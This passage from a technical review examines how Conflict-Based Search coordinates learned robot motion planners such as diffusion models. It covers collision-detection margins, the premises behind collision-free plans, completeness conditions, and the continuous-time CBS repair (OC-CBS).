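That guarantee covers only collisions between robots. MMD relies on the planner's training and another soft penalty to avoid walls and other fixed obstacles.

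In *Spatially Conditioned Trajectory Diffusion*, Nudelman, Atzmon and Tirer (2026) tested MMD-xECBS on 100 new maps, with ten problems per map for each team size and a 180-second limit. It solved 67.8 percent of the problems with 3 robots and 15.1 percent with 15. In the examples they show, some of MMD's paths run into obstacles.

The test was hard for MMD because its model was trained only on straight paths across an empty map. Only the obstacle penalty could steer robots around obstacles, since the training data contained none. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about CBS, and they don't measure how MMD performs on maps it was trained for.

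Nudelman and colleagues' own model takes the map as an input. They trained it on about 45,000 single-robot paths across 4,500 maps and combined it with the same search. The combination solved 96.7 percent of the problems with 3 robots and 60.3 percent of those with 15. To check that the model used the map, they gave it the wrong one in a separate single-robot test. The share of paths that avoided the real obstacles fell from 87.3 to 7.6 percent.

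A better model thus made the system more reliable without any change to the coordinator. The constraints between robots are still soft, so the system depends on the comparison in CBS, as MMD does.

### Making the constraints hard

Projection can also enforce constraints during denoising, by replacing an invalid path with the nearest valid one. Liang, Christopher and colleagues (2025) use projection in *Simultaneous Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Projected Diffusion Models*, where a learned model plans for all robots together, without CBS. They criticise MMD for not ensuring that its diffusion models produce valid paths, especially among dense obstacles.

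Projection is dependable when the set of valid paths is convex, meaning that any blend of two valid paths is also valid. Speed limits have this property, but collision avoidance doesn't, because a robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right while the average of the two paths goes through the pillar. The theoretical guarantee that Liang and colleagues cite covers only convex constraints. For collisions, they use an optimisation method that gradually tightens penalties on the remaining violations, which makes valid paths much more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

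They report higher success rates than competing planners, including in crowded spaces. Nudelman and colleagues obtained much lower success rates with the same method on their maps: 33.3 percent with 3 robots, 3.7 percent with 6 and 0 percent with 9. They had to approximate rectangular obstacles with sets of disks, because the projection handles only circles. They did not run their planned checks of how this change affected the results, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

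*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (He, Shaoul and Li, 2026) combines projection with CBS. Its planner, MDOC, works by denoising but is not a learned policy, because it has no neural network and needs no training data. It requires an exact model of how the robot moves, so it could not replace a learned policy when the robot's dynamics are unknown.

At each denoising step, MDOC generates a batch of candidate sequences of control commands and simulates the path each would produce. During the simulation, it corrects any command that would take the robot too close to an obstacle or into a sphere forbidden by CBS. It then averages the corrected paths, giving more weight to those with lower costs, and uses the average for the next step.

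The correction uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot at distance *D* from the centre of a forbidden sphere with radius *r*, the function is *b* = *D*² − *r*². Each command must satisfy

*b*(next) ≥ (1 − γΔ*h*) × *b*(now),

where Δ*h* is the length of a time step and γ sets how quickly the safety margin may shrink. Suppose *r* is 0.1, the robot is 0.2 from the centre and γΔ*h* is 0.5. Then *b* is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 and may fall to no less than 0.015, so the robot must stay at least 0.158 from the centre at the next step. One step later the limit is 0.132. The robot can keep approaching the sphere but never enters it. If a command would break the rule, MDOC substitutes the closest command that satisfies a linear approximation of it.

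He and colleagues prove that the simulated paths stay safe at every time step if the robot starts in a safe position, some safe command exists at every step, and the commands include enough margin to cover the error of the linear approximation. They also state that any plan returned by the combined system, MDOC-CBS, obeys the robots' dynamics and contains no collisions at the time steps it checks.

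The first proof covers individual simulated paths, but MDOC returns a weighted average of them, which can run through an obstacle even when every simulated path is safe. MDOC-CBS therefore still needs its feasibility check, which discards any infeasible path before a node is added to the tree. Most of its failures on maps with random obstacles occurred when a robot hit an obstacle and the planner had no valid path to return.

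The paper also claims that, if a plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as computation increases. This assumes that MDOC has the same property for a single robot and that the search eventually expands every node. The published algorithm always takes the node with the fewest conflicts, which does not guarantee that every node is expanded.

In the experiments, MDOC-CBS handled up to 20 robots on small maps and 40 on larger ones, and usually planned 5 to 10 times faster than MMD-CBS. With eight robots in the circle test on an empty map, it took an average of 37 seconds, compared with 271 for MMD-CBS. The comparison omits MMD's faster variants, so it does not show that MDOC-CBS would beat MMD-xECBS.

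He and colleagues also found that MDOC-CBS produced shorter and smoother paths. On the Conveyor map with six robots, MMD-CBS sent all six through the narrow corridors, while MDOC-CBS sent only two and routed the other four around the outside. The outside routes are an improvement if the robots only need to reach their goals, but they don't follow the examples if the robots are supposed to use the corridors, as in the original MMD experiments.

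### Arms that follow learned hand movements

CBS can also run after a learned policy has finished. Many policies for handling objects produce paths for abstract hands without specifying which robot arm should follow each path or how its joints should move. *Embodying Multi-Hand Manipulation Policies by Searching the Assignment and Null Spaces* (Shaoul, Li and Likhachev, 2026) uses CBS to make both choices for several arms at once.

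This is possible because an arm with more than six joints usually has infinitely many ways to hold its hand in a given position, just as a person can move an elbow while keeping the hand flat on a table. The single-arm planner, a form of A\*, searches these alternatives while keeping the hand exactly on its prescribed path.

The coordinator handles two types of conflict. If two arms choose the same hand path, one child node forbids the first arm from using it and the other forbids the second. If two arms collide, each child forbids one arm from occupying a point of the collision at that time. Both pairs of constraints are mutually disjunctive. They are also hard constraints, because the planner discards every arm position that violates one.

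Shaoul and colleagues prove that the method finds a plan whenever one exists within the finite set of joint movements that its planner searches. Unlike in MDOC-CBS, choosing the node with the fewest conflicts does not endanger this guarantee. Because the hand paths have a fixed length and the planner searches finitely many arm movements, the number of possible paths is finite. Each new constraint removes at least one of them, so no branch can continue forever. The method may still miss a solution that needs finer joint adjustments. It also cannot alter the policy's hand paths, so it finds no plan if the arms cannot follow those paths together.

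The evaluation covered 450 simulated problems with up to six arms and a five-second limit. The method had the highest success rate of those compared, slightly ahead of the researchers' own prioritised planners, and took about 0.64 seconds on average. The standard approach, in which each arm follows its hand path with the nearest joint positions, was faster when it worked but rarely found a valid plan. Some of the simulated hand paths resembled the output of learned policies but did not come from them. The method also ran on three physical arms, which rotated a cloth, flipped a box and pushed objects across a surface.

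### Speed without a diffusion model

Planning times of 10 seconds or more are a serious drawback in a warehouse where new tasks arrive constantly. *Real-Time Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Safe-Interval Search and Learning-Guided Repair*, by Kumar, Predeck and colleagues, reports a planner two to three orders of magnitude faster than diffusion planners. The authors work at Amazon, which uses large fleets of warehouse robots.

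Their method first plans for the robots in order of priority, using a fast search over the periods when each grid cell is free. If conflicts remain or some robots have no path, it removes a few robots' paths and plans them again. A small learned model chooses which robots to replan, but it contributes little, so nearly all the speed comes from conventional search. In one test with 20 robots, repairs succeeded in 63.7 percent of cases with the model and 62.1 percent with random choices.

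With up to 20 robots, the planner took less than a second and solved almost every problem. Kumar and colleagues did not run MMD themselves, but compared their times with its published time of 10 to 15 seconds for nine robots, measured on a different computer and with different map layouts. They also cite a success rate of about 50 percent for MMD with nine robots at a bottleneck, which matches the original paper's result for MMD-CBS on one map. MMD-xECBS solved every problem of that size there.

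Their task is also easier in some ways, because the robots move between grid cells, start and stop instantly, and leave the grid soon after reaching their goals. But such differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

*Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models* compares MMD with a conventional grid planner, which helps explain what the extra time achieves. On the Conveyor map with 20 robots, the grid planner solved all ten problems and every variant of MMD failed. But only about 5 percent of the grid planner's paths used the corridors as the training examples did, compared with 96 percent for MMD-xECBS with 15 robots, the largest team MMD could handle there. Weighting the grid planner toward routes common in the examples raised its share to only about 11 percent. Kumar and colleagues accept that their planner does not reproduce learned movement patterns either, but they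 do not consider this a problem for industry, where floors are usually laid out for robots that move in straight lines and turn at right angles.

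## Why a returned plan is free of collisions, premise by premise

A diffusion model can break the constraints it receives, yet CBS will not return a plan in which the robots collide. The argument for this is short and applies to any planner, learned or not. It has five premises:

1. CBS returns a plan only if its check finds no conflict.
2. The check misses no conflict between the volumes it compares.
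3. Each reported space-time volume contains the agent's whole body along the path that the agent will follow.
4. Every moving thing in the space has a reported volume.
5. The check covers the whole period of the plan, including the time that agents spend parked at their goals.

Suppose two moving things collided while following a returned plan exactly. Each has a reported volume, and both volumes would contain the point of contact at that moment. The check covers that moment, so it would have found the overlap, and CBS would not have returned the plan. A returned plan is therefore free of collisions if followed exactly, but this argument doesn't cover a robot that departs from it.

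The first premise depends on a few lines of code that compare a node's paths before CBS returns them. Veerapaneni and colleagues apply this comparison to the reported volumes. A programmer could break the premise by making CBS return the plan with the fewest conflicts when time runs out, instead of reporting failure.

### A planner that ignores its constraints

None of the five premises requires a planner to satisfy its constraints, and Veerapaneni and colleagues' procedure does not check this either. It puts whatever path the planner returns into the child node and adds the node to the open list.

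Suppose the planner for mouse 1 in the earlier example ignores every constraint and always returns the path S1, A1, D, G1. In the left child, CBS forbids mouse 1 from being at D at step 2, but the planner returns the same path, so this child has the same cost as the root, 6, and the same conflict. In the right child, mouse 2 obeys its constraint by waiting, which gives a valid plan with a cost of 7.

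Ordinary CBS takes the cheapest node first, so it takes the left child and splits it again. One of the new children costs 6 and contains the collision, while the other costs 7 and is valid. After 100 splits, the open list holds 100 valid plans that cost 7 and one colliding plan that costs 6, and CBS takes the colliding one again. CBS repeats this until it runs out of time or memory, then returns nothing.

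Greedy CBS does better when only one planner violates its constraints. Because it ranks nodes by conflicts before cost, it picks the conflict-free child after the first split and returns a plan in which mouse 2 gives way. If both planners violate their constraints, every node contains the conflict and greedy CBS also runs until its time limit.

In all these cases, CBS never returns a plan with collisions. A planner that violates its constraints can still waste search time and prevent CBS from returning any plan. This is why the CBS variants of MMD, whose constraints are soft, failed only by running out of time.

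The coordinator could also check directly whether a path violates a constraint. A constraint describes a region of space and time, so the coordinator can compare that region with the reported volume and treat any overlap as a failure to plan. In the mouse example, CBS would then discard the left child and return the right one. But it might also discard a branch in which a second call to a diffusion model would have produced a path that satisfies the constraint.

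Other faults in a policy, such as needless detours or poor training data, do not affect the argument either, so it still holds if a manufacturer retrains the network. It also holds when constraints eliminate valid plans, as the two-step bans described earlier do, because such constraints change only which plans CBS can find. Users no longer need to trust the policy to avoid other robots, but they do need to trust the checking program and the volume reports.

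### Collisions between two checks

The second premise is harder to satisfy in continuous time than on a grid. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding with Continuous Time* (2019), which adapts CBS to moves of any duration, assumes in its analysis that the program detects a collision if and only if one exists, but notes that building such a detector is not trivial.

A detector can report a conflict that never happens (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Walker and Sturtevant (2019), in *Collision Detection for Agents in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, advise against ever using a method that produces false negatives, because it can approve a plan with a collision. They accept false positives, which can keep the search from finding the best plan, or any plan at all, but do not make a returned plan unsafe.

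The simplest detector compares the robots' positions at regular intervals, so it can miss collisions. Veerapaneni and colleagues used one that checked every 0.1 seconds of simulated time, for robots between 0.1 and 0.8 metres across. Suppose two disk-shaped robots, each 0.1 metres wide, approach head-on at a combined speed of 3 metres per second. From the moment their fronts touch until their backs separate, they move 0.2 metres relative to each other. This takes 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07 seconds, so the whole overlap can fall between two checks.

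The whole collision can therefore happen between two checks. At one check, the robots' centres might be 0.15 metres apart, which leaves a gap of 0.05 metres between their bodies. By the next check, the robots have moved 0.3 metres relative to each other, so their centres are again 0.15 metres apart, but they have switched sides. The program detects a gap both times and approves a plan in which the robots drive through each other. If the timing of the checks is random, the program misses about a third of such collisions.

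Lower speeds reduce the problem but don't remove it. For these robots, a head-on collision lasts at least as long as the interval between checks if the combined speed is 2 metres per second or less. But if the robots' centres pass 0.08 metres to the side of each other, the bodies overlap for only 0.12 metres of relative movement, and the program can miss this glancing contact at any combined speed above 1.2 metres per second.

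A safety margin solves the problem. Let *h* be the time between checks and *v* the highest speed at which the gap between the two robots can shrink or grow. If the robots touch at some instant, the nearest check is at most *h*/2 before or after it. The gap is zero at the moment of contact and can change by at most *v* × *h*/2 by the time of that check. The program therefore catches every collision if it reports a conflict whenever it finds a gap of

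*v* × *h*/2

or less. In the example, the margin is 3 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.15 metres, so the program would flag the gap of 0.05 metres at either check. The formula also covers robots that touch midway between two checks and then back away.

The speed limit must apply to every point on a robot's body, since a turning robot can hit something without its centre moving. If a robot 0.8 metres long rotates on the spot at 2 radians per second, its ends move at 0.8 metres per second.

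Robotics researchers have long used this idea in other forms. In *Efficient Dynamic Collision Detection using Expanded Geometry Models*, Baginski tests a robot arm only at selected points along its path, but slightly enlarges the model of the arm so that the tests also cover the movement between those points. In *Continuous Collision Checking*, Lamiraux (2019) uses the distance between two bodies and a limit on their relative speed to calculate a period in which they cannot touch. For example, robots 3 metres apart with a combined speed of at most 3 metres per second need no further check for almost a second.

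The margin produces false positives. Two robots 0.1 metres wide could pass each other in a corridor 0.3 metres wide, but a program with a margin of 0.15 metres would reject the plan because the gap between them would be at most 0.1 metres. Checking every 0.01 seconds would cut the margin to 0.015 metres but would require ten times as many comparisons. The program could also calculate *v* from the reported paths instead of using the robots' top speeds, so robots passing slowly would need less room.

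For simple shapes, a program can avoid sampling altogether. Walker and Sturtevant give an exact formula for disks that move at constant velocity. If P is the position of one centre relative to the other at time 0, and V is the relative velocity, the squared distance between the centres at time *t* is

|V|²*t*² + 2(P·V)*t* + |P|².

The disks overlap while the squared distance between their centres is less than (*r*₁ + *r*₂)², where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their radii. For the two robots above, whose centres start 0.15 metres apart, setting the two sides equal gives 9*t*² − 0.9*t* + 0.0225 = 0.01. The solutions are *t* = 0.017 and *t* = 0.083 seconds, so the program finds a collision that starts and ends between the checks at 0 and 0.1 seconds. With constant acceleration, the equation is similar but has powers up to *t*⁴. For irregular shapes, the program can enclose each stretch of movement in a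 box and compare the boxes, which causes false positives but no false negatives.

Rounding errors can still cause an otherwise exact program to miss a collision. *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection* (2020) tests detectors on cases whose exact answers came from a symbolic mathematics program, and counts missed collisions and false alarms separately. The second premise requires a conservative detector, which *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection* (2021) defines as one that reports every real collision, even if it also raises false alarms.

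Combrink and colleagues make the opposite choice for extremely short overlaps. Their program ignores any overlap too brief to distinguish from rounding error, and they acknowledge that a permissive treatment can make an algorithm unsound. The practical effect is tiny. In their example of a 1,000-second plan, the shortest interval they require the program to handle is about 2.2 microseconds. Robots closing at 3 metres per second move about 7 micrometres in that time, which even a very small margin would cover.

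### A load missing from the volume

Even a perfect detector can miss a collision if a reported volume is wrong. Suppose two robots, each 0.6 metres wide, carry pallets 1.2 metres wide but report only their own bodies. CBS finds a plan in which the robots pass with a gap of 0.5 metres between them. Each pallet sticks out 0.3 metres on either side of its robot, so the two overhangs in the gap total 0.6 metres and the pallets collide. Neither a longer search nor a better policy would reveal the mistake.

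The same error can arise in less obvious ways. A robot may extend an arm that its stated outline leaves out. Its map may also be shifted by 0.2 metres relative to the coordinator's, which makes every position it reports wrong by that amount. This is a particular risk in mixed fleets, where each manufacturer may build its own maps. A manufacturer that deliberately misreports volumes to gain an advantage poses a different problem from these honest mistakes.

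The plan() interface leaves another gap. A planner returns its path and its volume separately, and the procedure of Veerapaneni and colleagues checks the volumes but returns the paths. If a software fault made the two disagree, the robot would perform a different movement from the one CBS approved. The coordinator can prevent this by calculating the volume itself from the path and the robot's outline. In their experiments every robot had a fixed outline, so the path and outline defined the volume.

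Industry already exchanges some of this information. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a specification from the German car industry association, requires each robot to send its physical properties, such as its size, to the central system. It also illustrates how a load extends a robot's bounding box. According to The Robot Report, version 3.0 lets robots plan their own routes between given waypoints and share the paths with the central system. The central system can therefore receive paths and dimensions without access to the planner. However, VDA excludes safety requirements from the specification, so compliance does not show that the reported dimensions are correct.

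### People, other machines and walls

CBS compares only the volumes it receives. If a person steps into a corridor that a robot will pass through, CBS has no volume for the person and finds no conflict. The same applies to a human-driven forklift or a robot not registered with the coordinator. *Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models* acknowledges that its method needs to know the motion of all moving obstacles in advance, and that this may be impossible when robots operate next to humans.

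Some of these things can join the plan as agents. A cleaning machine with a fixed timetable, for example, could have a simple planner that returns its scheduled path if the constraints allow it and reports failure otherwise. When a robot's path conflicts with the machine's, CBS discards the branch that constrains the machine and continues with the one that constrains the robot.

This does not work for a person whose movements are unpredictable. A safe volume would have to contain every place the person could reach. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, it would extend 15 metres in each direction after 10 seconds, closing most corridors to robots. The operator can either keep people out of the area or equip the robots to detect them during the journey. In the second case, their safety no longer comes from CBS.

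The five premises do not cover walls, because walls do not move. Like MMD, the protocol of Veerapaneni and colleagues relies on each agent's own planner to avoid fixed obstacles, so a path through a wall passes the check if no other robot is there at the same time.

This gap is more serious with planners such as MMD, whose soft penalties do not reliably keep paths out of walls. *DiRecT* (2026), a newer diffusion planner tested on the four MMD maps, optimises paths with hard constraints against collisions with obstacles and other robots instead of penalties. This should make paths through obstacles less common, but the coordinator still depends on the planner's optimisation succeeding.

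The coordinator can remove this dependence if it has an accurate map of the fixed obstacles. It already receives each robot's volume, so it can compare that with the map and reject any path that overlaps a wall. This check does not depend on how the planner works. It is only as accurate as the map, so it will miss an unmapped obstacle such as a box left in a corridor overnight.

### Robots that have already arrived

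Suppose robot A reaches its goal in a doorway at 8 seconds and parks there, and robot B drives through the doorway at 12 seconds. A program would miss this collision if it stored robot A's path as a list of positions ending at 8 seconds and compared the two robots only while both lists had entries.

The formal definitions exclude this error because agents stay at their goals. Combrink and colleagues make this explicit by ending every valid plan with an infinite wait. A finite check is enough, because the program extends every path to the time when the last robot arrives. Nothing moves after that, so the comparison at that moment also covers all later times.

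The error is nevertheless easy to make when combining standard parts. Walker and Sturtevant's method for calculating a safe delay treats agents as if they appeared at the start of a movement and disappeared at its end. This is correct for comparing two movements, but the program must then add waiting and parking as movements with zero velocity.

Robots that have not yet set off need the same treatment. In the tests of MMD on larger maps, robots started 10 time steps apart, and those already moving had to avoid the ones still at their starting points. If the coordinator leaves a robot out of the next round of planning because it has no task, CBS may send another robot through the spot where the idle one is parked.

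### Checking the premises from outside the planner

None of the premises requires anyone to inspect a neural network, although they need different kinds of evidence.

| Premise | How to check it without opening the planner |
|---|---|
| CBS returns only plans that pass its check | Inspect the coordinator's code, and run a second, independently written checker on every finished plan |
| The check misses no conflict | Prove that the detection method is conservative, including its margin and rounding, and test it on collisions with known exact answers |
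| Each volume contains the agent's body and path | Measure the robot with its load, calculate the volume centrally, and compare reported paths with tracked positions in trial runs |
| Every moving thing has a volume | Control access to the area, and compare what cameras detect with the list of registered agents |
| The check covers the whole period | Inspect how the code extends paths, and test it with robots parked in other robots' way |

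The premises about the returned plan, the detector and the period covered concern the coordinator's own software, so engineers can prove them once for a given version of the code. The coordinator can also check part of each volume report. Combrink and colleagues require a valid path to begin at the agent's start, end at its goal and contain no jumps. The coordinator can test the path it receives for all three, and can check that the agent's speed along it stays below the speed assumed in the safety margin.

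Analysis of the code cannot establish how large a loaded robot is or whether there are unregistered people or machines in the building. Measurements and trial runs provide evidence only about the conditions at the time, and a robot may pick up a wider pallet an hour later. An operator therefore has to keep checking these two premises while the robots are in use, for instance by measuring each load where a robot collects it.

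## When the search returns no plan

The five premises apply only to plans that CBS returns. CBS may return nothing because no plan exists, as when two robots must swap ends of a narrow corridor, or because the constraint tree grows too large to search within the time limit. It can also miss a plan that exists, however long it runs. In Veerapaneni and colleagues' procedure, the coordinator returns "No solution found" in all these cases, so an operator cannot tell from the message whether to wait longer, change the task or replace a planner.

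### Two conditions for completeness

Veerapaneni and colleagues give two conditions under which their protocol eventually finds a valid plan for every solvable problem. Each agent's planner must find a path that obeys its constraints, at a bounded cost, whenever such a path exists. The constraints in each split must also be mutually disjunctive, so that no valid plan violates both.

The bound on cost keeps the search finite. Without it, a planner might return longer and longer detours along the branch that permits a valid plan, and CBS would never reach the end of that branch. The proof also assumes that CBS expands the lowest-cost node first. The experiments used greedy CBS, so the guarantee would not have covered them even with perfect planners.

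Learned planners generally fail the condition on planners, because a policy may report failure when a path exists if its training never covered the situation. Suppose both mice in the earlier example use policies trained in open rooms, where a detour always worked and waiting never helped. When CBS bars mouse 1 from D at step 2, its policy tries only detours, reaches dead ends and reports failure. Mouse 2's policy does the same in the other child node. CBS then has no nodes left and reports no solution, although a one-step wait would have given a plan with a cost of 7.

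Such failures can be frequent. The reinforcement-learning policy of Veerapaneni and colleagues succeeded in only 35 percent of queries with constraints, though some of the failed queries may have had no valid answer. If both robots in a conflict used a policy with this success rate and failed independently, CBS would have no plan for either child node in about 42 percent of splits (0.65 × 0.65).

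A diffusion model more often returns a path that breaks the constraint. Generating more paths helps only if the model sometimes produces the kind of path the robot needs. A model whose training examples all circle an obstacle counterclockwise may almost never produce a clockwise path, even when that is the only way through.

Conventional planners can fail too. Veerapaneni and colleagues also used a planner that grows a tree of random movements and cannot make a robot wait, so it sometimes returns no plan when waiting would work. An engineer can find this limitation by reading the algorithm and correct it, whereas testing a neural network gives only its success rate on the cases tested.

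A manufacturer can meet the condition by backing up the policy with a systematic search. The reinforcement-learning planner already backtracks at dead ends. If it went on to try every sequence of its movements up to a certain length, it would find any valid path up to that length, and the policy would affect only how soon. But ten possible movements give 10²⁰ sequences of twenty movements, far too many to try in the 5 to 10 seconds that the experiments allowed per query. A\* needs far less work because it recognises states it has already reached, but its paths may lack the learned pattern of movement.

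### A safe plan that both branches lose

Veerapaneni and colleagues' experiments did not meet the condition on constraints either. After a collision at a point *p*, each child node barred one of the robots from a square 0.1 metres wide around *p* for 2.5 seconds.

Suppose robots A and B, each 0.4 metres wide and moving at 1 metre per second, both reach *p* after 10 seconds. One child bars A from the square between 10 and 12.5 seconds, and the other bars B for the same period. A plan in which A crosses *p* at 10 seconds and B crosses it at 12 is safe. Each robot takes half a second to pass over the square, so A has left by 10.25 seconds and B does not enter until 11.75. But A is in the square at 10 seconds and B is in it at 12, so the plan violates both constraints and neither child permits it.

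This often adds only a short delay. In the child node that constrains B, A crosses at 10 seconds and B enters the square when it reopens at 12.5 seconds. CBS can return this plan, in which B crosses 0.75 seconds later than in the lost plan.

The loss is more serious when timing is tight. Suppose *p* is in a doorway that a cleaning machine with a fixed timetable will block from 12.5 seconds onward, and neither robot can get there sooner than before. Both robots must pass through the doorway by 12.5 seconds, but each child node forbids one of them from doing so. CBS keeps adding constraints until it reaches its time limit, even though a safe plan existed from the start.

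Shortening the ban does not solve the problem, because one robot can always leave *p* in the first half of the period and the other can arrive in the second half. Only bans on a single instant, like the one-step bans on a grid, would be mutually disjunctive.

In continuous time, however, a robot can get around such a ban by arriving a moment later. Suppose the constraint applies to the instant when the robots first touch. A delay of 1 millisecond satisfies it, but the robots still collide, 1 millisecond later. The planner may respond to the next constraint by adding half a millisecond, then a quarter, and so on. Even infinitely many of these delays add up to only 2 milliseconds, so the search never resolves the collision. This cannot happen on a grid, because the shortest wait is a whole time step. A ban on a single point in space has the same weakness, since the robot can satisfy it with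 a negligible change of route.

Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore chose constraints that force a real change of path, and accepted that the protocol is incomplete in continuous space and time. They describe how to design meaningful, mutually disjunctive constraints for continuous time as an unsolved question. Researchers recently found an answer for robots that move along a fixed graph, after discovering that an earlier one was wrong.

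### How Continuous-time CBS lost its guarantee

*Multi-Agent Pathfinding with Continuous Time* introduced Continuous-time CBS (CCBS) in 2019, with a theorem that the algorithm is sound, complete and optimal. The robots keep to a graph but can wait for any length of time. CCBS forbids a robot from starting a particular action during a particular period, rather than closing a place. In one of the paper's examples, two robots both start a move at time 2 and collide on the way. Each child node delays one robot until the other will be out of the way. One forbids the first robot from starting its move before time 3.74, and the other forbids the second from starting before 3.31.

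These constraints work when both robots are moving; the error was in the constraints for waiting robots. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Conflict Based Search with Continuous-Time* that researchers had been using two different constraints for this case, neither of which gives the guarantees in the theorem.

The constraint in the original proof forbids a wait of one exact duration. *Conflict-Based Search for Multi Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (Wu, Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives the example of a ban on waiting for 2.0 time units. The robot can still wait for 2.01, 2.001 or 2.0001 units and cause the same collision, so the search may never end, even though the split loses no valid plan.

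The public CCBS program instead bars the waiting robot from its vertex for as long as the moving robot would overlap it. This usually lets the search finish, but it can eliminate valid plans, as the 2.5-second ban does. In an example from Li and colleagues, robot 2 is parked at its goal and robot 1 has to drive through. One child node forbids robot 1 from ever moving to that vertex, because robot 2 would always be there. The other bars robot 2 from the vertex at the time of the original collision. Both exclude the plan in which robot 1 waits, robot 2 moves aside a little later, and robot 2 returns after robot 1 has passed.

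Combrink and colleagues constructed a problem with four robots in which this loss leads to a worse plan. Robot 2 is parked in robot 1's way and can move aside only to a vertex that robot 3 crosses at time 1. In the best plan, robot 2 lets robot 3 pass first, and the total cost is 9. But CCBS requires robot 2 to be gone by time 0.793. Robot 3 then has to wait, which also delays robot 4 behind it, and the cost rises to 10.707.

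Such cases seem to be rare. Combrink and colleagues compared CCBS with a corrected algorithm on 15,462 test problems that both solved, and CCBS returned a worse plan for 11, all on maps with few alternative routes. The comparison leaves out any problem in which CCBS eliminated every valid plan and never finished.

### The repair

Li and colleagues found mutually disjunctive constraints for a moving and a waiting robot, but proved that the search could still run forever with these constraints alone. They doubted that a repair of this type was possible. In August 2025, Combrink and colleagues published such a repair, Optimal Continuous-time CBS (OC-CBS), which builds on the same constraints.

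In the four-robot problem, if robot 1 starts its move at time 0, it overlaps robot 2's vertex from 0.793 to 1.5. OC-CBS divides this period of about 0.707 in half. One child forbids robot 1 from starting the move between 0 and 0.354, and the other forbids robot 2 from being at the vertex between 1.147 and 1.5. If robot 1 starts in its forbidden period, its overlap with the vertex shifts by less than 0.354, so it still covers 1.147 to 1.5. The robots then collide if robot 2 is at the vertex at any point between those two times. No valid plan therefore violates both constraints, and the plan that costs 9 remains available.

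This alone does not resolve the conflict, because robot 2 can obey its constraint by leaving at exactly 1.147, well after robot 1 has hit it. OC-CBS therefore also forbids robot 2 to start any move out of the vertex between 1.147 and 1.5. Combrink and colleagues prove that, with this addition, every split makes progress by removing at least a minimum amount of time from a robot's options, closing one of the periods in which a move could start, or lengthening the robot's plan by at least a minimum amount.

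They use this to prove that the search ends. Only finitely many sequences of moves cost no more than the best plan. If the search went on forever, some branch would return to one of these sequences infinitely often, with fewer possible timings each time, but no timing would be left after finitely many splits. OC-CBS is therefore exact and solution complete, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. It is somewhat slower than CCBS, and solved about 10 percent fewer problems on grid maps within 30 seconds.

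The guarantees are simpler to recover if the model of movement is less flexible. Li and colleagues prove that CCBS is complete and optimal when every wait lasts a fixed unit of time. Wu and colleagues present an algorithm with the same guarantees for robots that can wait for any length of time, but they treat a robot as occupying both ends of an edge while crossing it, which rules out some safe movements.

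OC-CBS returns nothing until it has found the best plan, so a user who stops it early gets no plan. AOC-CBS, which Combrink and colleagues published in 2026, addresses this by also trying to repair the colliding plans in its constraint tree while it searches. It keeps the paths that conflict with no others and replans the remaining robots around them. It stores the lowest-cost valid plan found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any valid plan. If the stored plan has a cost of 110 and the bound is 100, the plan's cost is at most 10 percent above that of the best plan, and the user can decide whether to stop. However, AOC-CBS has nothing to return until it finds its first valid plan, and the proof does not limit how long that can take.

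### Why the repair does not extend to learned planners

All these results assume a conventional planner that returns the lowest-cost path under its constraints, and the lower bound in AOC-CBS depends on this. If a learned planner adds needless waits, as in the earlier mouse example, the bound is too high and the coordinator may report a suboptimal plan as optimal.

Combrink and colleagues' proof for OC-CBS also requires the planner to start every move at the earliest safe moment, which prevents it from responding to each constraint with a smaller delay than the last. A typical policy's training does not ensure this. The proof further requires a finite list of moves, each with a fixed duration. A diffusion model can shift any point of a path by any amount, so the search has no finite list of move sequences to exhaust. A reinforcement-learning policy that chooses from a fixed set of movements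 comes closer to meeting these requirements, but it is still not guaranteed to return the optimal path or the earliest timing.

The plan() interface of Veerapaneni and colleagues would also have to change, because it describes constraints only as regions of space and time. OC-CBS forbids particular moves, and AOC-CBS requires advance knowledge of which moves of different robots conflict. Both therefore need a graph of each robot's possible moves, which a manufacturer with a secret planner may not provide.

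A learned policy that chooses moves from the robots' graphs could instead propose repairs to colliding plans without weakening these guarantees. The proofs for AOC-CBS allow any repair method, because the algorithm accepts a repair only if it is a valid plan, and the lower bound comes from the conventional search. If the policy failed every time, the search would still find a plan eventually. This arrangement suits an operator who has a conventional model of every robot and wants to find plans faster. It does not help if the policy is the only planner available.

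### What the robots do without a new plan

While the coordinator has no valid plan, the robots need a fallback. They can stay parked, continue with the last valid plan or stop where they are. Each fallback is a plan with one path per robot, so the coordinator can check it for conflicts in advance.

Staying parked is safe if every robot is stationary, no two overlap, and nothing else moves through the space. Path-finding research often assumes these conditions hold. Wu and colleagues, for example, assume that agents at their starting points never conflict. In a building, the coordinator has to check the conditions, including whether any loads the robots carry overlap.

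Parking becomes less safe when other robots are still carrying out an earlier plan. Suppose robot C is parked without a new path at a junction that robot D will cross in 30 seconds. C can stay for slightly less than 30 seconds before it needs a path or D has to stop. When AOC-CBS repairs a plan, it calculates this deadline for each robot that still needs a path and plans for those with the earliest deadlines first. A robot has no deadline if no other robot's path will disturb it. An aircraft in flight has a deadline of zero because it cannot stay where it is.

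Continuing with the last valid plan is the better option for robots that are already moving. Suppose ten robots are 20 seconds into a plan when a new task arrives, and the coordinator can't find a plan that includes it. If all ten carry on, they remain free of collisions because CBS checked the old plan to its end, and the new task has to wait. The coordinator must therefore keep the old plan until a new one passes the check. It must also switch all the robots at once, because CBS has not compared paths from the old plan with paths from the new one. The new plan must start from the robots' positions at the moment of the switch, which the coordinator can read from the old plan.

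The old plan is an unsafe fallback if it no longer matches the situation, for instance because a robot has broken down in a corridor that others are about to use. It is also unsafe if it covers only the next 10 seconds and ends with robots in motion. Combrink and colleagues rule out the second case by requiring every plan to end with each agent in a state where it can remain indefinitely without conflict. The robots then never depend on the next search succeeding. They start parked without conflict, each new plan is conflict-free and leaves them parked again, and if a search fails they finish the plan they have.

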